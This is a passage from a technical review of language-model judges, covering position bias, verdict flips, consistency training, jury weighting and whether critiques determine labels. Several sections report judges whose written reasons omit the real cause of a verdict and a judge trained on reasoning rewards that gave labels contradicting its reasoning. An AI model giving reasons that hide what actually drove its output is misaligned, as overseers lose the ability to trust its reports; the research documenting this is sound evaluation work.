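*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against replacing scores with labels. The researchers tested whether judges reward qualities irrelevant to the task, such as an assertive tone, needlessly complex language or flattery. Four open models scored each response separately from 1 to 7 and also compared responses in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers computed the scores from the probabilities of the seven numbers and combined the pairwise verdicts from both orders of presentation.

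One experiment used 400 prompts, each with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. GPT-4 wrote a response that followed all the rules and then rewrote it in a more appealing style. The judges had instructions to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie.

The other experiment used real conversations from MT-Bench. Each judge first chose between two responses. Then o3-mini rewrote the losing response in one of the three styles, with instructions not to change the facts or even the errors, and the judge chose again. A flip means the judge switched to the rewritten response.

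| Judge | Ties at equal quality, scores | Ties at equal quality, labels | Flips, scores | Flips, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.6% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 86.5% | 6.5% | 10.2% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.0% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 32.3% |

On average, pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases and scores in about 9%. All three styles had nearly the same effect, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones. The flips don't measure accuracy, since the "worse" response was the one the judge had ranked lower.

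Some of this difference may be insensitivity rather than robustness. Suppose a judge would rate two responses 5.2 and 5.0, and an assertive tone raises the second to 5.3. A direct comparison flips, but if the judge rounds its scores to whole numbers, both responses get a 5 before and after the change. The judge has the same bias in both cases, but the rounded scores are too coarse to show it. They would also fail to show a real improvement of 0.3.

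The high tie rates raise the same suspicion. Averages over seven probabilities should almost never be identical. Either the researchers rounded them or the judges put nearly all their probability on one number, and either would hide small differences.

Some of those ties may be wrong. In an example from the paper, one formatting rule forbids the words "yes" and "no". The original response about the Arctic follows the rule, but the assertive version breaks it by calling the region "no place for the faint of heart". A careful judge should prefer the original rather than give both the same score.

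The best evidence that scores are robust comes from pairs where one response broke one, two or all three formatting rules. Without any change in style, both scores and pairwise verdicts usually favored the response that followed the rules. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise verdicts became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two rules, but scores stayed almost as accurate. An insensitive judge would have tied these pairs or guessed, so the scores must have reflected the rules more than the tone.

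But this task suits scoring unusually well. A judge can check three explicit rules without seeing another response, and the number of rules followed gives the scale a natural reference point. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that scores are steadier when a judge can check a criterion against something definite. Scores may be less reliable for an essay or a travel blog post.

The paper's leaderboard experiment illustrates that scores can be stable without being correct. Tripathi and colleagues ranked six models from MT-Bench with each method, then made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models rose considerably under pairwise judging and moved less under scoring. But the stability of the scores isn't worth much, because they had placed GPT-4, by far the strongest of the six, among the bottom three before the change.

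A fairer test would first make the two methods equally sensitive. The developer could widen the range in which the pairwise judge calls a tie until it detects small but real differences only as often as scoring does, then compare how often each method flips. If pairwise verdicts still flipped much more often, the scores' lower sensitivity could no longer explain the gap.

Tripathi and colleagues also leave explanations before the verdict for future work, so their pairwise results apply most directly to judges that give only a label. Jayarao and colleagues found that their 4B Qwen judge was harder to sway with its reasoning trace on. A critique-then-label judge may therefore flip less often than 35% of the time, but showing whether it can match the 9% would require comparing it directly with a critique-then-score judge under the same distractions.

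## Why pairwise judgments can be asymmetric

Fang and colleagues also objected that scores can produce asymmetric evaluations. "Asymmetric" could refer to three different faults, and the best-documented one affects pairwise judges, not scalar scores.

A position effect occurs when the verdict changes after the two responses swap places. For example, the judge might pick whichever response comes first. This can happen only if the judge reads both responses in one input. A scalar reward model scores each response alone, so their order can't affect its scores.

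Two scores are linked when the judge writes them in one output, because the second score comes after the first:

p(s_A, s_B | x) = p(s_A | x) · p(s_B | x, s_A)

When a judge scores two responses together, the first score can affect the second. A judge that has just given A an 8 might give B a 7 to mark it as worse, even if B would have received an 8 on its own. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one 8B judge to write both scores together and another to score one response at a time, and the scores written together were further apart. Wider gaps make ties rarer, so they aren't necessarily a fault, but each score then depends on both responses.

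A judge that critiques two responses separately can penalize one for something it forgives in the other. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-V3. The task was to shorten a sentence about manufacturers "all around the globe" without losing any meaning, and both responses left out the global scope. One critique treated the omission as minor and led to a score of 8, while the other treated it as the loss of an important detail and led to a 6. When the same model compared the responses directly, it called a tie.

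| Form | Position effect | Linked scores | Uneven standards between separate critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | No | No | No |
| Critique-then-score, one response at a time | No | No | Yes |
| Critique-then-score, both responses together | Yes | Yes | No, the critique is shared |
| Bare label | Yes | No | No |
| Critique-then-label | Yes | No | No, the critique is shared |

A shared critique can still be unfair to one response, but the judge can at least see both responses when it writes about an omission. The asymmetry objection applies to critique-then-score judges but not to scalar rewards. However, replacing a critique-then-score judge's scores with labels introduces position effects if the judge previously scored one response at a time.

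### A model of position bias

Suppose d is the difference in quality between A and B, as the judge assesses it, and b is the judge's bias toward whichever response comes first. With both measured in log-odds,

P(A wins when A comes first) = σ(d + b)

P(A wins when A comes second) = σ(d − b)

If d is 0.5 and b is 1, A wins with probability 0.82 when it comes first and 0.38 when it comes second. A negative b favors the second response. Swapping the order flips the judge's most likely verdict whenever the bias b is larger in absolute value than the quality difference d. A bias of 1 would therefore not flip the most likely verdict on a pair with a difference of 3.

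Averaging the log-odds from the two orders removes the bias, because ((d + b) + (d − b)) / 2 = d. In the example, the result is 0.5, or a probability of 0.62. Statisticians added order effects to the Bradley–Terry model long before language model judges existed. *DIAL* (2026), which applies the idea to judge models, cites work from 1977.

The first measurements fit this model well. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and ChatGPT compare answers to 80 questions by writing two scores on one line. They instructed the judge not to let the order affect its judgment. Swapping the order of answers from Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT changed 46.3% of GPT-4's verdicts and 82.5% of ChatGPT's. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna won 2.5% of comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second.

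Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4's verdict on only 5% of pairs when Vicuna's opponent was the weaker Alpaca-13B. Most flips occurred when GPT-4 scored the two answers within one point of each other, and its verdicts were fairly stable when the gap was three points or more. These judges are long out of date, but *Judging the Judges* (2025) also found that position bias depends strongly on the quality gap and only weakly on the length of the text.

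The model is less realistic in treating b as a constant. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the position bias of three judges that compared summaries as −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If these estimates are log-odds, Claude Haiku 4.5 would choose the second of two equally good summaries 91% of the time. A judge with a bias near zero can still change its verdict when the order is swapped, because biases toward the first and second positions partly cancel in the average. Among 142 order-dependent results from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge chose the summary shown second in both orders 68 times and the one shown first in both orders 38 times.

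The direction can also change between tasks. GPT-4o mini favored the second summary in that experiment, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* it chose the first response in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. This small sample suggests that developers shouldn't estimate b on one task and use it to correct verdicts on another.

Some of the bias may come from the names of the options rather than their positions. *CalibraEval* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that verdicts can change when only the identifiers, such as "A" and "B", are swapped. Averaging over both orders cancels both biases if the first response is always called A, because each response then gets each position and each letter once.

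### How often recent judges flip

In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tested four small judges that wrote brief reasoning before giving a label. The table combines their results with two sets from 2025. Feng and colleagues also count a change from a win to a tie, which raises their figures.

| Source | Judge | JudgeBench | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaik and colleagues | Qwen 3 1.7B | 50.4% | 37.9% (MT-Bench) |
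| Shaik and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | 31.5% | 17.2% (MT-Bench) |
| Shaik and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B | 37.3% | 17.3% (MT-Bench) |
| Shaik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 19.2% (MT-Bench) |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4% | 44.1% (PPE Correctness) |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | J1 8B | 27.7% | 36.8% (PPE Correctness) |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | J1 70B | 20.6% | 21.9% (PPE Correctness) |
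| Feng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | – | 76.2% (own pairs) |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen 3 4B | – | 44.4% (own pairs) |
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 25.3% (own pairs) |

Flip rates can include randomness. If a judge with d = 0.5 and no position bias draws its labels at random, two runs disagree 47% of the time. A bias of 1 raises this only to 58%. To rule out randomness, Shaik and colleagues always took the most likely token and ran 100 pairs twice in the same order. No verdict changed between the runs, but swapping the responses changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge.

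A judge can choose the same response in both orders and still be wrong. In the same experiment, the judges were correct on only 60% to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where they made the same choice both times.

Much larger models also flip when the responses are close in quality. Feng and colleagues built an easy test from answers by six models of very different strength and a hard test from six answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency was about three times as high on the hard test, where even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs. Human judges were inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks, so the problem isn't unique to language models. The hard test is more relevant to best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, where the judge usually compares responses from a single model.

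### Whether a critique reduces flips

In the model above, a critique prevents flips only if it increases d relative to b. A critique that doubled both would make the judge more confident in its choice under each order but would not prevent any flips.

In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues measured how much a judge's preference, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed when the responses swapped places. GPT-4o's labels on RewardBench changed by an average of 0.086 with a short explanation and 0.087 without one, but the average squared change was 0.083 with the explanation and 0.037 without it.

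A number between 0 and 1 is close to its square only when it is near 0 or 1. So with an explanation, GPT-4o nearly always either kept its preference or reversed it completely, with complete reversals on about 8% of pairs. Without an explanation, the total effect was the same size but included many moderate shifts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the explanation raised the average change on RewardBench from 0.329 to 0.357 and lowered it on MT-Bench from 0.355 to 0.312. A short explanation therefore didn't reliably reduce position bias, and for GPT-4o it made the remaining bias harder to see in the label probabilities.

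*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports larger effects in a different setting, choices between economic options. Reasoning before choosing raised the estimated position bias of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.17 to 2.63 and changed Qwen 3 8B's from 0.31 to −1.14. But reasoning also generally made the choices more deterministic, so the other influences on them may have grown too. These figures alone therefore don't show that flips became more common.

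Jayarao and colleagues found that turning on a judge's reasoning trace made its verdicts more consistent when the order of the two responses was swapped. On hard chat, the trace raised consistency by 5 to 12 points, depending on the type of bias they tested.

*Tampered ML* (2026) helps explain why flips persist even in strong models that reason. In its experiments, models compared original machine learning research with a version containing a planted flaw. When a model chose the original in only one of the two orders, another model checked whether the written rationale for that correct choice identified the flaw. It did in more than 86% of cases for the more capable models, and in 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though that model had one of the most visible position effects.

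So the order seems to have affected whether these models noticed the flaw. They weren't simply picking a position and getting lucky. In the earlier formula for critique-then-label judges, the order changes p(c | x), the probability of writing a given critique, and the label then follows from a different critique. Even when the models were right in both orders, the order changed their stated confidence and the length of their reasoning.

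A long reasoning trace is therefore worth trying with a small judge, but a critique doesn't replace the swap test. The evidence comes mostly from prompted models and doesn't show whether a judge fine-tuned to write a critique before its label flips less often than a label-only judge trained on the same pairs.

### Judging both orders

The usual remedy is to run the judge once in each order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends accepting the verdict if the two runs agree and recording a tie if they don't. This doubles the compute and can discard a lot of information. The 8B J1 judge would return a tie on more than a third of PPE Correctness pairs, although each pair has a correct answer. The pair with d = 0.5 and b = 1 would also become a tie, even though the judge's two probabilities together favor A.

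If the developer can read the label probabilities, averaging them keeps this information. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, use the formula

p′(A beats B) = ½ · [p(A beats B, A first) + 1 − p(B beats A, B first)]

In the example, averaging the two probabilities gives (0.82 + 0.38) / 2 = 0.60, and averaging the log-odds gives 0.62. Under the simple model, both methods always choose the same winner, but their results differ more when the bias is large. With d = 0.5 and b = 4, the averaged probability is only 0.51, while the averaged log-odds still give 0.62.

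How much averaging over the two orders helps depends on how often the judge changes its verdict when the responses are swapped. Wang and colleagues' Llama judge improved greatly, but GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points of accuracy on RewardBench with an explanation and 1.0 without one. For both judges, recording a tie gave a lower squared error than naming the winner favored by the averaged probabilities. A tie is therefore a reasonable choice when naming the wrong winner would be a serious mistake, but the averaged probability is better still if the application can use it.

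Running the judge more times with the answers in one order can't remove its position bias, but running it in both orders can offset that bias. In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared six runs in one order with six runs split evenly between both orders. Using both orders raised accuracy from 60.9% to 62.5% for GPT-4 and from 55.6% to 58.7% for ChatGPT. With only 80 questions, these gains amount to one to three questions, so the main reason to use both orders is that doing so can offset the bias, not the measured improvement.

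They also sent the 20% of comparisons with the most mixed verdicts to people. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 73.8%, above the 71.7% of an average annotator, for $23.10 instead of $30. This overstates the benefit, because the human answers came from the same majority vote that set the gold label, so those 20% were correct by definition. Still, disagreement between orders is a sensible way to choose which pairs people should check.

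A developer could save money by running the second order only when a flip is likely. If the judge favors the first response with log-odds L in the first run, it will favor the same response with log-odds L − 2b in the second, so it should flip only when L is less than 2b. But Shaik and colleagues found that the gap between the label scores in the first run predicted flips poorly. Its AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random flipping pair than to a random stable one, ranged from 0.52 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. This is further evidence that b varies from pair to pair, or that the reasoning had already pushed the probabilities toward certainty.

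A small classifier trained on the judge's hidden state just before the label did better, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.62 for Llama 3.1 8B. It worked about as well or better on MT-Bench without retraining. But the classifier needs access to the model's internals. Shaik and colleagues also didn't measure how many second runs it would save.

### Training judges to be consistent

Training a judge on both orders of a response pair may not be enough to make its verdicts consistent. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 8B on both orders instead of one random order, its flip rate on PPE Correctness stayed at about 37%. They then rewarded a correct verdict only if the judge was also correct in the other order. This is stricter than the bonus that Raychev and colleagues tried, which still rewarded verdicts that were correct in only one order.

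| J1 8B on PPE Correctness | Ordinary reward | Consistency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips | 36.8% | 28.7% |
| Right in both orders | 39.1% | 43.9% |
| Right in neither order | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy over both orders | 58.8% | 58.3% |

The third row follows from the accuracies reported for each order. The reward made flips less common, but judgments that were wrong in both orders increased slightly more than judgments that were right in both. The judge therefore became more stable without becoming more accurate on this test.

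The same caution applies to the comparison with pointwise judges, which score one response at a time. At 8B, the pointwise judge was strictly right on 53.8% of pairs and tied on 9.4%. Counting each tie as half right gives 58.5%, practically the same as the pairwise judge's average accuracy. The pointwise judge looks much better only if its 53.8% is compared with the 43.9% of pairs that the pairwise judge got right in both orders. At 70B, the pairwise judge was slightly ahead, at 72.6% to 71.9%. Scoring responses separately removes position effects, but it didn't produce better judgments overall in this experiment.

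FairJudge aims for consistency more broadly. Yang and colleagues first train the judge to imitate judgments with explicit criteria. They then use DPO on pairs of judgments to make it ignore the order, length and formatting of the responses. A final stage of reinforcement learning targets agreement between the judge's pairwise verdicts and its separate scores, not between its verdicts in the two response orders. The reward for this stage compares each output with reference scores and does not directly compare the judge's verdicts in the two modes.

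The 8B judge's pairwise verdicts matched its separate scores on 65.5% of test items, compared with 60.6% for its base model. Removing the DPO stage lowered agreement with human labels on one test from 76.8% to 75.7%. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the verdict changes when the two responses are swapped, so their results don't show how much the training reduced position bias.

### Weighting judges by reliability

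A developer can also combine several judges, which together form a jury. An ordinary average gives an erratic judge as much influence as a dependable one. Qian and colleagues instead estimate each judge's reliability from its comparisons, without human labels. After averaging over both orders, they assume that judge k prefers response i to response j with probability

σ((s_i − s_j) / t_k)

Here s_i and s_j are quality scores shared by all the judges, and t_k is judge k's noise level. If two responses' scores differ by 1, a judge with t = 0.5 prefers the higher-scoring one with probability 0.88, and a judge with t = 2 does so with probability 0.62. The method finds the scores and noise levels that best fit all the comparisons. A judge with a very strong position bias should get a high t, because averaging over both orders leaves its probabilities close to 0.5.

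The experiment used eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and SummEval, a collection of 1,600 summaries. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, averaged over four qualities.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Eight judges, average win probability | 0.452 |
| Eight judges, Bradley–Terry model with equal weights | 0.494 |
| Eight judges, Bradley–Terry model with reliability weights | 0.505 |
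| Best single judge, Bradley–Terry model | 0.504 |

Most of the gain came from fitting a single ranking, and the weights added about 0.01. The full jury performed about as well as Gemma 2 9B alone but needed far more runs. Comparing every pair of the 16 summaries of one article in both orders takes 240 runs per judge for each quality, or 1,920 for the jury.

The weights may be more useful for choosing a judge when no human labels are available. Judges with low estimated noise tended to agree more with people, with a correlation of 0.72 across the eight models. But the method rewards internal consistency, so if most of the judges prefer long responses, the weighted ranking will probably have the same bias. It also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

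## Whether the critique determines the label

A critique-then-label judge writes its reasons first, but it may favor one response before it writes anything. For example, a judge biased toward long responses could write that the longer response covers the topic more thoroughly, then give the matching label. Because this critique only justifies a preference the judge already had, it can't explain a gain in accuracy over a label given without a critique, and a person who checks it isn't checking what led to the label.

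A critique can determine the label without stating the judge's real reasons. For example, a judge that prefers longer responses may write a critique that favors the longer one without mentioning length, then choose the label that follows from the critique. Position bias can have the same effect.

### How reasons and labels come apart

One reason a critique may not determine the label is that the judge was trained on critiques written to fit a known label, such as those GPT-4o wrote for TruthfulJudge. The same problem arose in *JPO* (2026), a method for predicting the outcomes of criminal cases, where a teacher model that could see the court's judgment wrote explanations that argued backward from it. When the researchers made the teacher reason forward from the facts, the model trained on its explanations predicted sentences better. Its predictions also changed more reliably when legal experts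 edited a fact that should change the outcome, such as the quantity of drugs.

Rewarding only the label is another cause, because with two options a bad argument often leads to the correct label by luck. Suppose a judge finds the decisive reason in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest. It gets 75% right, and a third of its correct labels are lucky guesses. If such a judge has accuracy a, the lucky share of its correct labels is (1 − a) / a. Training rewards these guesses as much as the sound judgments. This kind of reward works better for open math problems, where a wrong argument rarely produces the right answer.

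### How often correct labels have wrong reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* measured how often judges chose the correct label but wrote a flawed critique. It used HelpSteer3, a set of preference pairs with reasons written by people, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's critique with the human one. Critiques were flawed for 26.1% of the correct labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a specialized 7B judge. On math problems, by contrast, right answers almost never came with invalid solutions.

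These two general models were right on about 82% and 80% of HelpSteer3 pairs, so luck alone would give 22% and 24%, but the actual rates are higher. Either the judges use cues that their critiques don't mention, or the comparison counts some valid critiques as flawed.

The comparison needs human critiques to work well. On 49 critiques that the researchers had checked by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 45 correctly when it compared their main arguments with a human critique, but only 36 when it judged the critiques directly.

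*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a finer measure, rationale consistency, which is the average share of the points in a human explanation that the judge also finds. GPT-5 splits each human explanation into separate points, and the researchers keep pairs with three to seven points. The judge lists five reasons, and another model matches them one to one with the human points, so a single vague reason can't count several times. The best of 19 models reached only about 0.4.

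The models o3 and o3-mini had similar label accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. On one pair, the prompt asked for advertisements for "Tips" with a limit of 100, which the annotators read as characters. They preferred response B partly because A broke the limit and left out the name. Both models chose B, but o3 identified both of A's faults, while o3-mini praised B's emoji and a heading that merely claimed the advertisements were short enough.

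*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a critique identifies the decisive reason given in a reference critique. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic response, but only because it has bullet points. The table shows results on HelpSteer3.

| Judge | Label accuracy | Correct labels with wrong reasons |
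|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5% | 29.5% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B, a specialized judge | 74.7% | 59.0% |

These judges differ by less than six points in accuracy but fivefold in their rate of wrong reasons. Thinking lowered that rate for GPT-5 and Claude but raised it for DeepSeek. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but that figure is not very informative because the model also wrote the reference critiques (here by merging several human reviews) and graded the matches.

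All three measures compare a judge's reasons with human ones, so they don't show whether those reasons produced the label. A judge can choose a response for its length and then give the same reason as the annotators, or it can have a valid reason that no annotator wrote down. The results also depend heavily on the measure. For the 12B judge in *EnGRICH*, only 17.1% of correct labels had unreliable critiques when critiques were judged by agreement on the main arguments, but the average overlap between its critiques and human ones was about 19 out of 100.

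### What label-only training does to the reasons

Reinforcement learning on labels can make a judge's reasons worse even as its accuracy rises. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen 3 14B this way, its HelpSteer3 accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct labels with wrong reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. Their 8B judge barely changed on either measure.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, label-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of reasons in which the judge praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. One would expect this from a judge that picks a winner and then defends the choice. Careful checking takes many tokens and adds little to the reward if a simpler cue usually gives the same label.

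### Whether better reasons raise accuracy

All four projects address this by also rewarding the critique, but only when the label is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* gives a reward of 1 for the correct label and a bonus if the critique's main arguments match those in a human critique. Most preference data has no human critiques, so the researchers train a second model to predict the bonus and keep updating it as the judge's critiques change. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus.

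*EnGRICH* replaces the single match score with a checklist. A model trained on 12,000 human critiques writes the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. Another model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the critique's score is

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, and an incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one. A critique with two matched points, one missing point and one incorrect point scores 4 / (4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57.

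*EnGRICH* also uses the checklist when every sampled judgment of a pair is wrong, because the rewards are then all equal and the judge learns nothing from the pair. It shows the judge its mistakes and the checklist, but not the gold label, and has it try again. If the new judgment has the right label, it replaces the failed one.

The table compares training on labels alone with training on labels and reasons.

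| Source | Judge | Test | Labels only | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* | Qwen 7B | Average of seven benchmarks | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen 3 14B | JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen 3 30B | JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | Qwen 3 30B | RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
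| Lai and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B | HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 73.1 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen 3 14B | HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen 3 14B | RewardBench 2 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| *EnGRICH* | Qwen 3 4B | Average of seven benchmarks | 65.9 | 69.2 |
| *EnGRICH* | Gemma 3 12B | Average of seven benchmarks | 67.4 | 70.3 |

The 63.4 in the first row is the mean of the seven published scores; the paper itself gives 64.8.

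Accuracy rose in every row, by 0.2 to 9.1 points. A judge's reasons can improve without its labels becoming much more accurate. Lai and colleagues' 8B judge gained only 0.2 points on HelpSteer3, even though its rate of wrong reasons fell from 44.6% to 34.6%.

The older methods also did much worse when *EnGRICH* reran them. Human-critique similarity scored 66.3 with the 4B model and 67.2 with the 12B model, and the rationale-consistency reward scored 65.9 and 66.6. These scores are level with or slightly below those of label-only training. The rerun wasn't entirely fair to rationale consistency, which could use only the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, while label-only training used all 60,000.

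Removing the checklist reward from *EnGRICH*'s own method lowered the 12B judge's average by about two points and raised its share of unreliable critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%, so rewarding reasons seems to help. But human critiques contain information that labels don't, which is also a problem in the TruthfulJudge comparison. A judge could learn from human critiques what to look for and become more accurate, even if the critique it writes at test time has no effect on the label.

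A judge's critique does not always determine its label. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a judge rewarded only for its reasoning learned to give labels that contradicted that reasoning.

Better reasons may matter more when the judge supplies training rewards. Lai and colleagues trained chatbots with their judges, and adding the reward for reasons raised the chatbots' average over eight benchmarks from 57.6 to 59.7 with the 8B judge and from 59.4 to 61.7 with the 14B judge. The chatbots' results correlated weakly with the judges' label accuracy on HelpSteer3 (0.37) but strongly with the share of pairs where the judge got both the label and the reasons right (0.95). These correlations come from a handful of judges, several of them variants of the same model. They are still consistent with the result for RRM-32B, which was as accurate as Qwen 3 14B but made the chatbot worse as training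 went on.

### Deleting or replacing the reasoning

The simplest causal test is to remove the critique. When Feng and colleagues told their judges to give only a verdict, most became less consistent. On the hard test, consistency got 52% worse for Qwen 3 30B, but the strongest judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. GPT-4o was likewise about as accurate when it gave only a label. A strong judge can often choose the label without writing a critique, so its critique may add little even when it is correct.

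Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that can open with a label and then explain it. The judges reasoned their way to the opposite label on at most 5.5% of pairs. This suggests that they decide early, though printing a label may itself commit them to it. On 12% to 49% of pairs, three Qwen 3 judges didn't open with a label. Forcing a choice at that point returned whichever response was shown first, so the judges apparently had no settled verdict yet on those pairs.

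When the judge reasons first, its label probabilities can't reveal an earlier decision either, as *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) comes closest to swapping one critique for another, though its judge reasons in internal vectors instead of words. The researchers changed a criterion in the instructions to favor a chosen response, saved the vectors the judge then produced, and gave them to the judge under the original instructions. Over 398 pairs, this moved the judge's preference toward the chosen response by an average of 2.75 in log-odds, enough to turn an even chance into 94%. Keeping the changed criterion throughout moved it by 4.58. The reasoning therefore accounted for a large part of the effect in this judge, but it is less certain that written critiques account for as much.

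None of these experiments involves editing a written critique. Swapping "A" and "B" throughout a critique would probably flip the label, since GPT-4o was almost certain of its label after writing an explanation, but this would only show that the label follows the text. To test the stated reason, a researcher would need to edit the response. For example, if the critique says that B miscounts, the researcher could correct the count and run the judge again. If the judge still rejects B and finds a new fault, the miscount probably wasn't the reason.

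### Planting a reason the judge doesn't mention

Another kind of test adds an irrelevant cue, so that researchers know what caused a change in the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attaches a made-up source or date to responses. Judges favored responses dated 2025 over those dated 1950. They favored responses attributed to experts most, followed by those attributed to other people, language models, and unknown sources. Their explanations didn't mention the dates or sources. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures: how often verdicts change with the cue and how often critiques acknowledge it.

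This is the clearest evidence that critiques can omit a real cause, but it doesn't show that they usually do, because most pairs contain no such label. In the *Tampered ML* experiments described earlier, when strong models chose correctly, their rationales usually identified the planted flaw.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to keep judges from changing their verdicts when source labels changed. The judges, five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries with the same content, both written by one model. The study attached false source labels to the summaries, then revealed the true ones. Judges that gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed it in 76% to 85% of cases. Prompting them with criteria such as accuracy and fluency hardly helped, with 76% to 82% of verdicts still changing. When judges had to quote evidence for each criterion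 before giving a verdict, and could not change those notes afterward, the rate fell to between 5% and 22%.

Part of that stability comes from the instructions, which forbid new evidence after the notes are locked. But locking also helped when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The padding moved at most 2% of verdicts toward the padded summary when the notes were locked, compared with 4% to 11% for ordinary judges and 9% to 14% for judges prompted with criteria. A list of criteria may give a judge more ways to justify a preference for length.

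A stricter version would make the label depend only on the critique. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (2026), one call lists evidence about both responses without naming a winner, and a second call chooses using only that list. The paper concludes that this makes judging worse. If so, judges ordinarily base their verdicts partly on things in the responses that the written evidence leaves out.

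### When judges prefer the more informative answer

Models that judge answers about pictures show the same gap between what they can work out and what they choose. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about the name of a park. The judge has to choose between an answer that the picture doesn't show the name and an answer that gives an invented name, supposedly read from a bench. When asked the question directly, the model answers that the name can't be determined, but as a judge it picks the answer with the invented name.

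They call this informativeness bias and measure it by splitting the pairs by whether people preferred the more informative answer. GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs where people did and 26.3% of the rest, a gap of 59.0 points. In a version of the test with answers of similar length, the gap was still 44.6 points, so length explains only part of it. Removing the picture lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy by one point, from 66.5% to 65.5%.

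These numbers show that the bias exists, but they don't measure how often a judge prefers an answer it could recognize as false. The evidence that judges do this consists of examples.

Zou and colleagues' remedy, BIRCH, has the judge write a reference text instead of an ordinary critique before it chooses. The judge corrects each answer against the picture, merges the corrected answers into the reference, and compares the original answers with it. If an answer names a Boeing 747 but the picture doesn't show which model the plane is, the reference says "a commercial airliner". Because the reference keeps every valid detail, the judge has less reason to reject an answer for saying more than the reference does.

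| GPT-4o as judge | Overall | More informative answer preferred by people | Less informative answer preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Its own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

BIRCH improved all eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested, on two benchmarks, though weaker judges gained less. It roughly doubled the running time of the one judge they timed. The improvement shows that text written before the verdict can change the label when writing it makes the judge do the necessary checking. But 45.3% is still worse than guessing. The judge sometimes fails to correct a false claim, and sometimes writes an accurate reference text but still picks the more informative but wrong answer.

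### Critiques as a guide to revision

A critique can be useful even if it didn't cause the label. If a judge writes that a solution miscounts the factors of 7, a person can check the count and a model can correct it, however the judge reached its verdict. A critique helps with revision if the fault is real and the critique is specific enough to act on.

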